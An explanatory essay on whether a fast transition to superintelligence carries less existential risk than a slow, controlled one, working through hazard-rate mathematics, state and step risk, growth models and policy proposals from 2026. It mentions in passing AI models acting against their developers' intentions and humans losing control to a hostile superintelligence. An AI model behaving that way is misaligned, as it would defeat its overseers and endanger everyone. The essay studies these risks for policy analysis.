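# Is a fast transition to superintelligence safer than a slow, controlled one?

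## What is being compared when a fast transition is set against a slow one?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Many people who study it think the period around its arrival will be dangerous, mainly because humans could lose control of the systems they have built. They disagree about how quickly the world should pass through that period. Some argue that it should move quickly because risk accumulates for as long as the danger lasts. Others argue that rushing adds more danger and leaves people too little time to notice mistakes, including irreversible ones.

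The transition runs from the first AI that can seriously endanger the world to a stable situation after superintelligence exists. Both sides want to avoid an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove might count even if everybody lived. Definitions of superintelligence vary more. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, US legislators Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill from September 2026, sets a lower bar than usual by including any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

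### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. It can change over time, and a graph of it makes a curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a mathematical study of how technological progress affects survival, call the area under that curve cumulative risk, or X. To get from X to a probability, cut the period into short intervals. The chance of surviving one interval is one minus the hazard in it, and the chance of surviving them all is the product of those factors. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches

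survival = e^(−X),

so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−X).

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates that a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to X = 0.12, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none happened earlier. The gap between X and the probability matters more when risks are large. Gan's benchmark for AI development at full speed has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to an X of about 1.386. Halving every hazard would reduce the probability to 50 percent rather than 37.5 percent.

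Suppose a slow transition has a hazard rate of 1 percent a year for 20 years, and a fast one has a rate of 5 percent a year for 3 years. The fast transition is five times as dangerous on any given day but safer overall. If haste makes the work itself more dangerous and raises the rate to 10 percent a year for those 3 years, the slow transition is safer.

| Transition | Hazard rate per year | Years | X | Total risk |
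|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 20 | 0.20 | 18.1% |
| Fast | 5% | 3 | 0.15 | 13.9% |
| Fast, with added danger from haste | 10% | 3 | 0.30 | 25.9% |

These rates are illustrations, not estimates, and the dispute is about which of the pictures is right. Compressing 20 years into 3 makes everything happen about 6.7 times as fast, so the fast transition is safer only if the hazard rate rises by less than that factor. If the slow transition's rate is 1 percent a year, the break-even rate is 6.7 percent a year. An advocate of speed can therefore accept that haste raises the danger in the short run, and showing that it does is not enough to refute the case for speed.

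The table also includes no risk for the fast world after its transition ends in year 3, while the slow world's transition continues until year 20. If a hazard of even 0.3 percent a year persisted through those 17 years, the fast world's total risk would rise to about 18 percent and its advantage would disappear. The case for speed therefore depends on the hazard rate falling to nearly zero once superintelligence exists. This is a version of what philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for the hypothesis and concede that earlier writers had largely asserted it without argument.

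### State risk and step risk

A constant rate of risk per year describes some dangers better than others. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risk and step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk accrues for each year that the world spends in a dangerous situation. For example, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could hit. Step risk comes from making a change, such as switching on a new kind of AI system whose behaviour nobody has yet seen. Waiting another year to switch it on does not change that risk unless somebody uses the year to make the system safer.

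Asteroids and other natural hazards contribute almost nothing to the comparison. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural rate of existential catastrophe below one in 870,000 a year, which comes to less than one in 43,000 over a 20-year transition. The state risks that could change which transition is safer are human-made: nuclear arsenals, engineered pathogens, and AI systems already in use.

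A launch with probability p of catastrophe multiplies the chance of survival by 1 − p, so the risk of launching and the risk from other dangers while waiting can be combined in one calculation. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, ten years of safety work would reduce this to 10 percent, and other dangers would add risk at a rate of 1 percent a year during the wait. Launching at once gives an 80 percent chance of survival. Waiting gives e^(−0.1) × 0.9, or 81.4 percent. The safety work alone would raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, but the other dangers reduce that gain to 1.4 points.

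*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats superintelligence as a single step of this sort. Risk spikes when the system appears and then probably stops growing, because either the catastrophe has happened or the system can prevent any others. This is a simplification, since companies build AI one model after another. Gan's account fits that process better and assigns AI both kinds of risk. The longer developers use a model, the more chances it has to act against their intentions, so state hazard accumulates with every month at a given level of capability. Training a stronger model adds step hazard in proportion to the increase in capability.

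On this account, slowing down spreads the same gain in capability over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A pause removes step hazard for as long as it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous. Both points treat safety knowledge as fixed, but in Gan's model safety research lowers both hazards for every later system. He also assumes that step hazard depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. If hurried steps are riskier than careful ones, slowing down reduces step hazard directly, and the third row of the table becomes more plausible than the second.

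### Early arrival and short duration

"Fast" can mean that superintelligence arrives early or that the dangerous period is short. People often want both or neither, but either can happen without the other.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, recommends both that superintelligence arrive later and that the transition to it take longer. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

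Superintelligence can also arrive late after a fast transition. In one policy that Gan studies, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the full-speed path of development. It reaches each level of capability some months later than it otherwise would, but in his scenario it still takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The company already holds a risky model while it does its safety research, so state hazard accumulates during the delay. A halt that began before any dangerous system existed would be a clearer example. If it ended in a sprint, using computers that had piled up unused, the world would get superintelligence late but pass through the dangerous period quickly.

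A transition can also be fast at first and slower at the end. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) and then pause briefly before full deployment.

Evidence for the safety of an early arrival date is not automatically evidence for the safety of a short dangerous stretch, because the two kinds of speed have different effects. An early arrival date shortens the time humanity is exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics without whatever help a superintelligence could give, but it also leaves people less time to prepare. A short dangerous stretch limits exposure to AI's own hazards, though it reduces the time available to study the systems that produce them.

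### What "heavily controlled" covers

The slow transition that people compare with a fast one usually comes with rules, of which licensing is the most familiar kind. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that under the Sanders and Casar bill, companies would need government authorisation to develop qualifying advanced models and approval before deploying them. Limits on computing power apply earlier in the process. One proposal that Gan examines would reserve at least 70 percent of a company's computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable, compared with half in his full-speed scenario.

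Staged release makes each advance depend on evidence of safety. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and putting safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold. An international agreement would extend such rules to rival countries. The AI Futures Project, for example, wants a slowdown that the United States and China can each verify.

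Slowness and control are separate, though the proposals bundle them. A chip shortage would slow everybody down without making anybody more careful. Two pauses in Gan's list of possible rules also show the difference. In one, all computing power goes to serving customers while capability stands still. In the other, the computing power that the pause frees goes to safety research. Only the second builds knowledge that lowers the hazard of later models.

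A strict-sounding rule doesn't guarantee a low total risk either. Gan also discusses capping existential risk at 1 percent a month for each company. A single company that stayed at the cap would accumulate a risk of about 16 percent over 18 months and 70 percent over ten years. Over a long transition, such a cap gives little protection unless the actual monthly risk stays far below it.

### Humanity's survival and the lives of people now alive

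"Better" is also ambiguous. The better transition could be the one with the lowest probability of existential catastrophe, or the one that gives people now alive the longest expected lives. The second standard takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the generations who may or may not come to exist, and existential risk dominates the comparison because a catastrophe would prevent all of them from existing.

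Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest calculation, people have on average 40 years left to live. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching now with a probability x of killing everybody raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when x is below about 97 percent. This threshold applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows safety to improve with time, a delay can be worthwhile, though usually of no more than a few years.

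The two standards can recommend very different dates. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while waiting a century would cut the launch risk to 5 percent but expose humanity to another 5 percent risk from other sources. Waiting would reduce the total risk to just under 10 percent, but almost everybody now alive would die before the launch. On Bostrom's figures, they could expect about 1,120 more years of life each from launching today and about 40 from waiting. Bostrom notes that in his earlier work, very long delays can be best by the impersonal standard if they lower existential risk.

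*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. A fast transition is *safer* than a slow one if it carries a lower total probability of existential catastrophe. Longer lives for the present population may be a good reason to hurry, but that reason is separate from safety.

### Positions in 2026

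In American politics, the case for speeding up rests mostly on innovation and competition with other countries. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for speed on grounds of survival, though for technology as a whole and not for AI alone. Bostrom would move fast and then pause, at least from the standpoint of people now alive. Those who want to "pace the frontier" would slow development of the most capable systems without giving up on them. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to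 help create the means for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in July in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The AI Futures Project's decade of delay is a much stronger version of the same idea. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act before another warning arrives. Writers disagree about who belongs in which camp, and Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, counts both Bostrom's paper and an essay by Amodei as arguments for acceleration.

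## Why might a shorter dangerous period carry less total risk?

If a danger adds risk every year it lasts, getting past it in fewer years reduces the total risk. Bostrom made this point informally in *Superintelligence* in 2014, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. Aschenbrenner formalized it mathematically in a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*.

In Aschenbrenner's model, workers and scientists produce either consumption goods or safety goods. The hazard rate rises with the output of consumption goods and falls with the output of safety goods. Growth always helps if safety goods have the stronger effect, while catastrophe is unavoidable if consumption goods have a far stronger effect. Aschenbrenner concentrated on the cases in between, and in the 2020 version he found that faster growth raises risk at first but improves humanity's chance of surviving in the long run.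 *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that a faster-growing economy faces bigger risks each year but for fewer years, because people sooner become rich enough to make safety a priority. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner concluded that stagnation is the risky choice and growth is the way to safety.

The economist Philip Trammell, who had advised on the early work, then joined Aschenbrenner as co-author. Their 2024 version is simpler and more general, and it isolates the effect of speed.

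### Adding up risk by technology level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, and not separately on policy. That level includes protective inventions as well as dangerous ones. At a given level, for example, many people might be able to engineer pathogens, but doctors might also be able to develop vaccines quickly.

Write δ(A) for the hazard rate at level A, and Ȧ for the speed at which technology advances. One can add up cumulative risk over technology levels instead of over time. Crossing a thin slice of technology, dA, takes dA/Ȧ years. Each of those years carries the hazard δ(A), so the slice adds δ(A) × dA/Ȧ to the total. Adding up all the slices gives

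X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

Because speed appears only in the denominator, doubling the speed through any stretch of technology halves the risk from that stretch and leaves the risk from every other stretch unchanged. This holds however dangerous the stretch is, even if the hazard is still rising at the end of it.

A small example shows why the result is easy to miss. Suppose that technology advances by one level a year. The hazard rate is 1 percent a year between levels 0 and 10, rises to 4 percent between levels 10 and 20, returns to 1 percent between levels 20 and 30, and is zero after that. We can compare this world with one where technology advances twice as fast.

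| Year | Risk so far at normal speed | Risk so far at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 22.1% |
| 15 | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 39.3% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 45.1% | 25.9% |

Acceleration more than doubles the risk over the first ten years, because the fast world reaches the worst stretch in year 5 instead of year 10. But by year 15 the fast world has finished the dangerous period, while the slow world is only halfway through its worst stretch. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether this difference in timing explains an "illusion of risky growth". They add that somebody who cares mainly about the near future can still have good reason to slow down.

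Acceleration here means that the world reaches every later level sooner. Moving quickly to a dangerous level and then staying there does not reduce the total risk. Suppose the fast world in the example reaches level 15 after seven and a half years and then waits there until year 15, when the slow world would have arrived. It spends ten years instead of five at a hazard of 4 percent, and its total risk rises from 45 percent to about 53 percent.

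The argument also depends on X being finite. If the hazard rate levels off above zero and stays there, X is infinite and catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed. A temporary increase in speed then doesn't change the probability of long-run survival, though a permanent one sometimes does. For instance, if the hazard is inversely proportional to the technology level, a world whose technology grows by a fixed amount each year will eventually suffer a catastrophe, but one whose technology grows by a fixed percentage may never suffer one.

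Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer something close to a dominance argument. Either advanced technology eventually makes the world safe, in which case acceleration brings safety sooner, or it never does, in which case acceleration cannot lower a chance of permanent survival that is already zero. In the second case, acceleration can still bring the catastrophe sooner. A world that stopped developing technology at a 0.1 percent annual risk of catastrophe would last about 1,000 years on average, compared with about 100 years for one that continued to a permanent annual risk of 1 percent. Someone who thinks safety will never come therefore has a reason to go slowly, even though doing so would not make permanent survival more likely.

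### Why permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain

If technology stops advancing for good, the hazard rate in this model stays constant. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival is about 90 percent after a century, 37 percent after a thousand years and 0.005 percent after ten thousand, and it approaches zero as the period grows. Returning to an earlier state doesn't help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in disaster.

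The stagnation result rules out a permanent stop as a route to safety, but the risk added by a limited pause depends on how high the hazard is while the pause lasts. At the same hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a 20-year pause adds only about 2 percentage points of risk.

It also assumes that the hazard stays the same once technology stops. In the discussion of the 2019 draft, one commenter expected the hazard to fall because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Another replied that nuclear weapons and other existing threats would remain, and suggested that the intuition might come from imagining a world where safety research continues while everything else stands still. The hazard could fall towards zero in that world, but the 2024 model counts safety research as technology, so technology would not have stopped. Likewise, if only AI development halted, people could still work on vaccines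 or on relations between nuclear powers.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and could easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, uses the paper to argue against slowing down in general. But according to a passage it quotes from the paper, the safest growth rate can be finite if hurried experiments are riskier than spaced-out ones. Even when the safest rate is positive, it may be lower than the rate at which a technology is now advancing.

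### Why risk might fall as societies grow richer

The argument so far doesn't show that the hazard will ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, speeding it up would be a gamble that this trend will reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it would reverse because safety is a luxury, which people spend more on as they grow richer.

The idea resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, a pattern that some economists see in pollution. Poor countries tolerate dirty air while they industrialise. Once they are rich, further consumption matters less to them and clean air matters more, so they pay to clean up. Pollution therefore rises with income and then falls. In an existential risk Kuznets curve, the hazard rate would rise and fall in the same way.

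Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who decides how much consumption society should give up for safety. Society can do this by spending on safety measures, such as pandemic detection, or by banning profitable but risky activities. New technology allows more consumption but raises the hazard if policy stays the same. The planner can value the future as little as most governments do.

While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the future that a catastrophe would destroy is worth comparatively little. The planner therefore gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises as technology improves. Once society is rich enough, the planner starts giving up consumption to reduce the hazard, giving up a larger share as technology improves further, and the hazard then falls.

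Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ equals 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1.

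On the planner's best path, the benefit of slightly higher consumption must equal the expected loss from the extra hazard it brings. That loss is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of civilisation's future. If γ is greater than 1, the value of the future levels off while the benefit of extra consumption keeps shrinking, so the planner tolerates less and less hazard. With γ at 1.5, a fourfold rise in consumption eventually halves the tolerated hazard. If γ is less than 1, the benefit of extra consumption keeps pace with the value of the future, and the planner accepts a constant hazard for ever. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls, but so slowly that X is still infinite.

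Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic studies that put γ above 1. Their argument also requires that the hazard would fall if society held its consumption fixed and spent all its new wealth on safety. Otherwise, society could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink towards zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

Acceleration helps more in this version than in the one without policy. It still cuts the time spent at each level of risk, and the prospect of faster growth can also make people more careful now because they have a more valuable future to protect. Growth that is too slow can be fatal even if it never stops. With the values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Steady percentage growth is fast enough, since it eventually outpaces any fixed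 power of time.

The fast world in this model is also heavily regulated. Under the simulation's values, regulation in the long run reduces the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy by about 1.2 percent a year, halving it roughly every 58 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and that their paper does not support people who want to sacrifice little for safety. They think much of the benefit of growth is that it brings severe regulation sooner. Their argument therefore supports speed only in combination with control.

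### How much ten years are worth

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats its 75th year as the present. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, γ is 1.5, and the hazard rate today is 0.1 percent a year, a figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rate rises for about another 25 years and then declines. In this simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent.

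They then suppose that technology leaps forward ten years overnight. Humanity skips the risk that it would have run in those years. At 0.1 percent a year, rising by 2 percent annually, this is

0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1)/0.02 ≈ 0.011.

Reducing X by 0.011 multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011, raising it from 65 percent to about 65.7 percent.

If an existential catastrophe would deprive all future generations of life, a reduction of 0.7 percentage points matters a great deal. But it is small compared with the remaining 34 percent risk, and it assumes an instantaneous leap, which is the most favourable case. Passing through the same technology levels at double speed, in five years instead of ten, would reduce the risk by only about 0.36 points. A policy that brought technology forward by ten years but raised the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point in some other way would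 leave humanity worse off.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 percent is not a forecast either. The values also imply a very long time of perils. After the peak, the hazard eventually declines by about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Most of the cumulative risk comes after the peak, while the world is slowly getting safer. The transition to superintelligence that people debate today might last between one year and a few decades, and the case for hurrying through it requires the hazard to fall much faster at the end.

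Shortening a period removes more risk when the period is more dangerous. If a ten-year stretch carried a hazard of 5 percent a year, and that hazard depended only on the level of technology, crossing it in five years would reduce X by 0.25 and multiply the chance of survival by about 1.28. So the people who most fear the period around superintelligence have the most to gain from shortening it, provided that haste doesn't raise the hazard at each level of technology. That condition fails for hazards that increase with speed. A commenter on the 2019 draft compared the problem to choosing whether to walk or run through rain. Running keeps a person drier if the rain is falling, but not if the drops hang motionless in the air, because a runner hits as many of them as a walker.

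### Thorstad's objection to the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he observes that people who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies. Future technologies will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise, and anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why.

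Thorstad calculates that if risk is 20 percent a century until the perils end, the chance of reaching safety is 64 percent when they last two centuries, about 11 percent when they last ten, and close to zero when they last 50. This calculation depends on the perils ending, and he examines three reasons to think they will. Humanity might grow wiser, but he finds no account of how this would cut risk by the huge factor required. It might settle other planets, which would protect it from asteroids but would do little against a hostile superintelligence. Or it might grow rich enough to buy safety, as in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model. Thorstad considers this probably the best of the three arguments, but raises two doubts about it.

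In the 2020 model, risk comes from producing consumption goods. That suits climate change, but the risks from engineered pathogens and AI come mainly from advances in knowledge. Spending on safety may also fail to reduce such risks, and may create new ones. Thorstad's example is asteroid deflection technology, which could protect the Earth but could also let somebody steer an asteroid towards it.

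The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, which is doubtful for political reasons. Safety is a global public good. Every country benefits whether or not it pays, so each prefers to let others pay. Short election cycles and ordinary biases reduce spending further.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the Kuznets curve supplies the defence of the time of perils hypothesis that earlier writers left out, and they believe their revised model survives Thorstad's criticism. They have a good case on the source of the danger, since technology itself raises the hazard in the new model and the curve still bends downwards. The asteroid example is harder for them to answer because they assume that enough spending can always lower the hazard, and their conclusion fails wherever that assumption is false.

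The paper accepts that poor policy could weaken its result or even reverse it, and cites work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that spending on existential safety is far too low even by conventional economic standards. But underspending does not by itself make slowness safer. If a country with 15 percent of the world's people counted only 15 percent of the damage from a catastrophe, it would start spending on safety later and then tolerate a hazard about 4.6 times as high at each level of technology, using the simulation's values and holding the value of the future fixed. Humanity's prospects would be much worse, but the hazard would still fall as technology advanced, and faster progress would still reduce the total risk. Slowing down helps if protective policy improves over time even when wealth and technology don't grow.

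Thorstad also sets aside the version of the hypothesis that matters most here, in which superintelligence itself ends the time of perils. It might do so, for example, by putting civilisation under the control of a single body that could manage every other risk. He says this possibility raises questions about AI too difficult for his paper. His objections therefore leave open whether the hazard would collapse suddenly after a successful transition, but they do show that economic growth gives little reason to expect it to.

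### What changes when only AI speeds up

Readers of the 2019 draft had already asked whether they could learn anything about AI from a model of general economic growth. One commenter found Carl Shulman's criticisms persuasive, and another agreed that readers should not let such a simple model influence their beliefs very much. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, part of a review written with input from Trammell, dismissed some common objections as weak but judged others strong enough to keep the 2020 paper from changing people's views much.

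The model's timescale was one problem. In a November 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter called riceissa pointed out that the paper's graphs covered hundreds of years, whereas people worried about AI usually had 20 to 100 years in mind. Over the model's first century, speeding up growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction. Someone conceded in reply that if AI arrived within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of growth might never materialise, but added that different parameters, such as a higher growth rate, could shorten the curve to decades.

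The 2024 simulation has the same difficulty. At 2 percent annual growth, the world becomes about 22 percent richer in ten years, which is too little to greatly change how much people will sacrifice for safety before superintelligence arrives. AI could speed up growth, but then much of the new wealth would appear during the dangerous period, when governments would have little time to turn it into protection. For a transition lasting a few years, the wealth effect therefore adds little to the case for speed, which has to depend mainly on shorter exposure to the danger.

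Even that part of the case assumes sector-neutral acceleration, in which every technology and policy that affects the hazard moves forward together. In the ten-year leap, the world gets the next decade's more dangerous inventions along with its vaccines, safety methods and institutions. If only AI capabilities leapt forward, the world would have the AI of 2036 with the defences of 2026. That combination does not occur on the original path, so the integral does not include its hazard.

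Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Suppose the hazard rate is the danger from technology multiplied by a protective factor, which represents policies and tools and falls in proportion to the inverse square of time, however fast technology moves. If the danger from technology grows with the square root of time, X, the hazard rate added up over all time, is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5 percent. If the danger grows with time to the power of 1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Acceleration lowers the chance of survival here because it speeds up the growth of the danger without speeding up protection.

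Some advocates of faster AI overlook this condition. *AI acceleration*, published by Faster, please!, supposes that developing AI safely takes ten steps, and reasons that taking them in five years instead of 20 would mean less exposure to AI's dangers. This is right if each step carries the same hazard per year at either pace. But for that to be true, researchers would have to learn how to control AI systems four times as fast, and regulators and other institutions would have to adapt four times as fast too. The 2024 paper suggests choosing between technologies instead, noting that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

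A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* worried that going faster seems a strange response if risk is low today and developing AGI would make it very high. Within the model, however high the peak is, a world that will cross it anyway does best to cross it quickly, because waiting beforehand only adds the risk of the waiting years. The commenter suggested flattening the peak instead, by putting a larger share of resources into safety without slowing growth. Delay can help flatten it if people use the time to make the later technology less dangerous, but the simple integral leaves this out because it fixes the hazard at each level of technology in advance.

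An advocate of speed can reply that AI, unlike other technologies, can do research. If more capable systems also speed up work on vaccines, computer security and the control of AI itself, accelerating AI might come close to accelerating everything. Research is the part most likely to keep pace. Laws, treaties and trials on human patients depend on people and calendar time, so a faster AI system does not necessarily speed them up. The exposure argument applies to AI to the extent that protections against AI also speed up.

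## When does speed itself add risk?

The exposure argument rests on the assumption that speed changes how long we spend at each level of technology but not the hazard rate there, meaning the risk per unit of time. Opponents of a fast transition reject this assumption because they expect hurried developers to test less and everyone else to have less time to notice problems, which would raise the hazard rate at each level. If doubling the speed of development more than doubles the hazard rate, the faster transition is riskier.

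In the fourth section of their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner study a step hazard that depends on both the level of technology and how fast it is advancing. The hazard per year is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ, which we can call the speed exponent.

### The speed exponent

When researchers double their speed through some stretch of technology, they multiply the step hazard per year by 2^ζ and halve the time that the stretch takes. The risk from the stretch therefore changes by a factor of

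2^ζ × ½ = 2^(ζ−1).

If speed doubles when ζ is 2, the annual hazard quadruples but lasts half as long, so the risk doubles. When ζ is 0.5, the annual hazard rises to about 1.4 times its original level for half as long, so the risk falls by about 29 percent. When ζ is 1, the risk doesn't change. Pure state risk is the case where ζ is 0. Speed then has no effect on the annual hazard, so doubling the speed halves the risk.

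In 2016 the economist Charles Jones built a growth model around the case of ζ = 1. It treats research as Russian roulette, with each new technology carrying its own chance of disaster regardless of other conditions. In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a few destructive ones. If people have ten balls left to draw, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 18.3 percent whether they take one year or fifty. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, one reader similarly expected faster growth to make the hazard curve shorter in time and higher, leaving the area underneath much the same.

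A world that faces only step risk becomes safe as soon as it stops developing technology, but one that faces only state risk will eventually suffer a catastrophe if it stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that in Jones's models, including one about AI that he published in 2024, society does best to stop at some level of technology, but how fast it gets there doesn't affect the risk. If there is also some state risk and society is going to develop the technology anyway, a ζ of 1 favours speed, because moving faster reduces the state risk without increasing the step risk.

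The models of an AI company in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also have a ζ of 1, since training a stronger model adds the same step hazard at any pace. The paper compares taking more computing power for safety research from customers, which leaves the date of every advance unchanged, with taking it from capability research, which slows development. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability to 51 percent. With the same limit on how much service customers lose, the best rule tested that could also slow capability research did less than one percentage point better. The gain from slowing down is small partly because customers lose so much from delay in this scenario, and partly because the model assumes that speed itself adds no risk.

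### Safety that improves with the calendar

Acceleration can also be harmful when some protections don't speed up with it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample to their own main result, protection improves only with the passage of time, and acceleration reduces the chance of survival from about 13.5 percent to zero.

Technology grows with the square root of time in the slow world and with time to the power of 1.5 in the fast world. It starts at level 1 in both, and both worlds have the same protection on any given date.

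| | Slow world | Fast world |
|---|---|---|
| Year when technology reaches level 3 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Hazard rate at level 3, per year | 0.037 | 0.69 |
| Rate at which X grows there, per level | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Year when technology reaches level 10 | 99 | 3.6 |
| Hazard rate at level 10, per year | 0.001 | 0.46 |
| Rate at which X grows there, per level | 0.02 | 0.14 |

At level 10, the fast world is moving about 65 times as fast as the slow one, but its hazard rate is about 460 times as high. Acceleration reduces the risk only below about level 2.3, when it is still early on and the slow world has had little time to build protection. Above that level acceleration adds risk, the gap between the two worlds keeps widening, and the fast world's cumulative risk grows without limit.

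Milder acceleration also lowers the chance of survival. If technology grows with time to a power k below 1, X equals 1/(1 − k). Raising k from 0.5 to 0.8 increases X from 2 to 5 and cuts the chance of survival to 0.7 percent.

The example is extreme because it assumes technology contributes nothing to protection. In practice, better tools help, and people build some safeguards in response to new dangers. But if some of the protection against AI comes from experience that takes years to gather, a fast transition leaves less of that protection in place at every level of capability, whatever the value of ζ.

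### The best duration when waiting and hurrying are both dangerous

A real transition would probably contain both state risk and step risk. Suppose the world has a fixed technological distance to cover, from the first AI that can endanger it to a stable situation after superintelligence exists, and covers it at a steady pace in T years. State risk adds s for each year. Let k be the step risk of covering the whole distance in a single year. Taking T years divides the speed by T, so the step hazard is k/T^ζ a year, which over T years adds up to kT^(1−ζ). The total is

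X = sT + kT^(1−ζ).

When ζ is above 1, a longer transition increases the first term and reduces the second. X is lowest when one more year would add as much state risk as it removed in step risk, which happens at

T = (k(ζ − 1)/s)^(1/ζ).

The table shows the total probability of catastrophe with ζ = 2 and k = 0.5, at three levels of state risk. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger.

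| Duration | s = 0.1% a year | s = 1% a year | s = 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39.4% | 40.0% | 42.3% |
| 2 years | 22.3% | 23.7% | 29.5% |
| 7 years | 7.5% | 13.2% | 34.4% |
| 20 years | 4.4% | 20.1% | 64.1% |
| Best duration | about 22 years | about 7 years | about 3 years |

In the middle column, a two-year transition is too fast and a 20-year transition is too slow. People who agree about the dangers of haste can still want very different durations if one thinks each year of waiting adds a 0.1 percent risk and another thinks it adds 5 percent. With ζ = 2, missing the best duration by a factor of two in either direction raises the risk modestly. At a state risk of 1 percent, a transition of three and a half or 14 years has a risk of about 16 percent, compared with 13 percent at the best duration.

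The value of ζ mostly affects how much slowing down reduces the risk. At the same state risk of 1 percent, the best duration is about 7 years when ζ is 1.2, between 8 and 9 years when it is 1.5, and between 4 and 5 years when it is 3. A one-year transition has a 40 percent risk. Choosing the best duration lowers that only to 34 percent when ζ is 1.2, but to 7 percent when it is 3.

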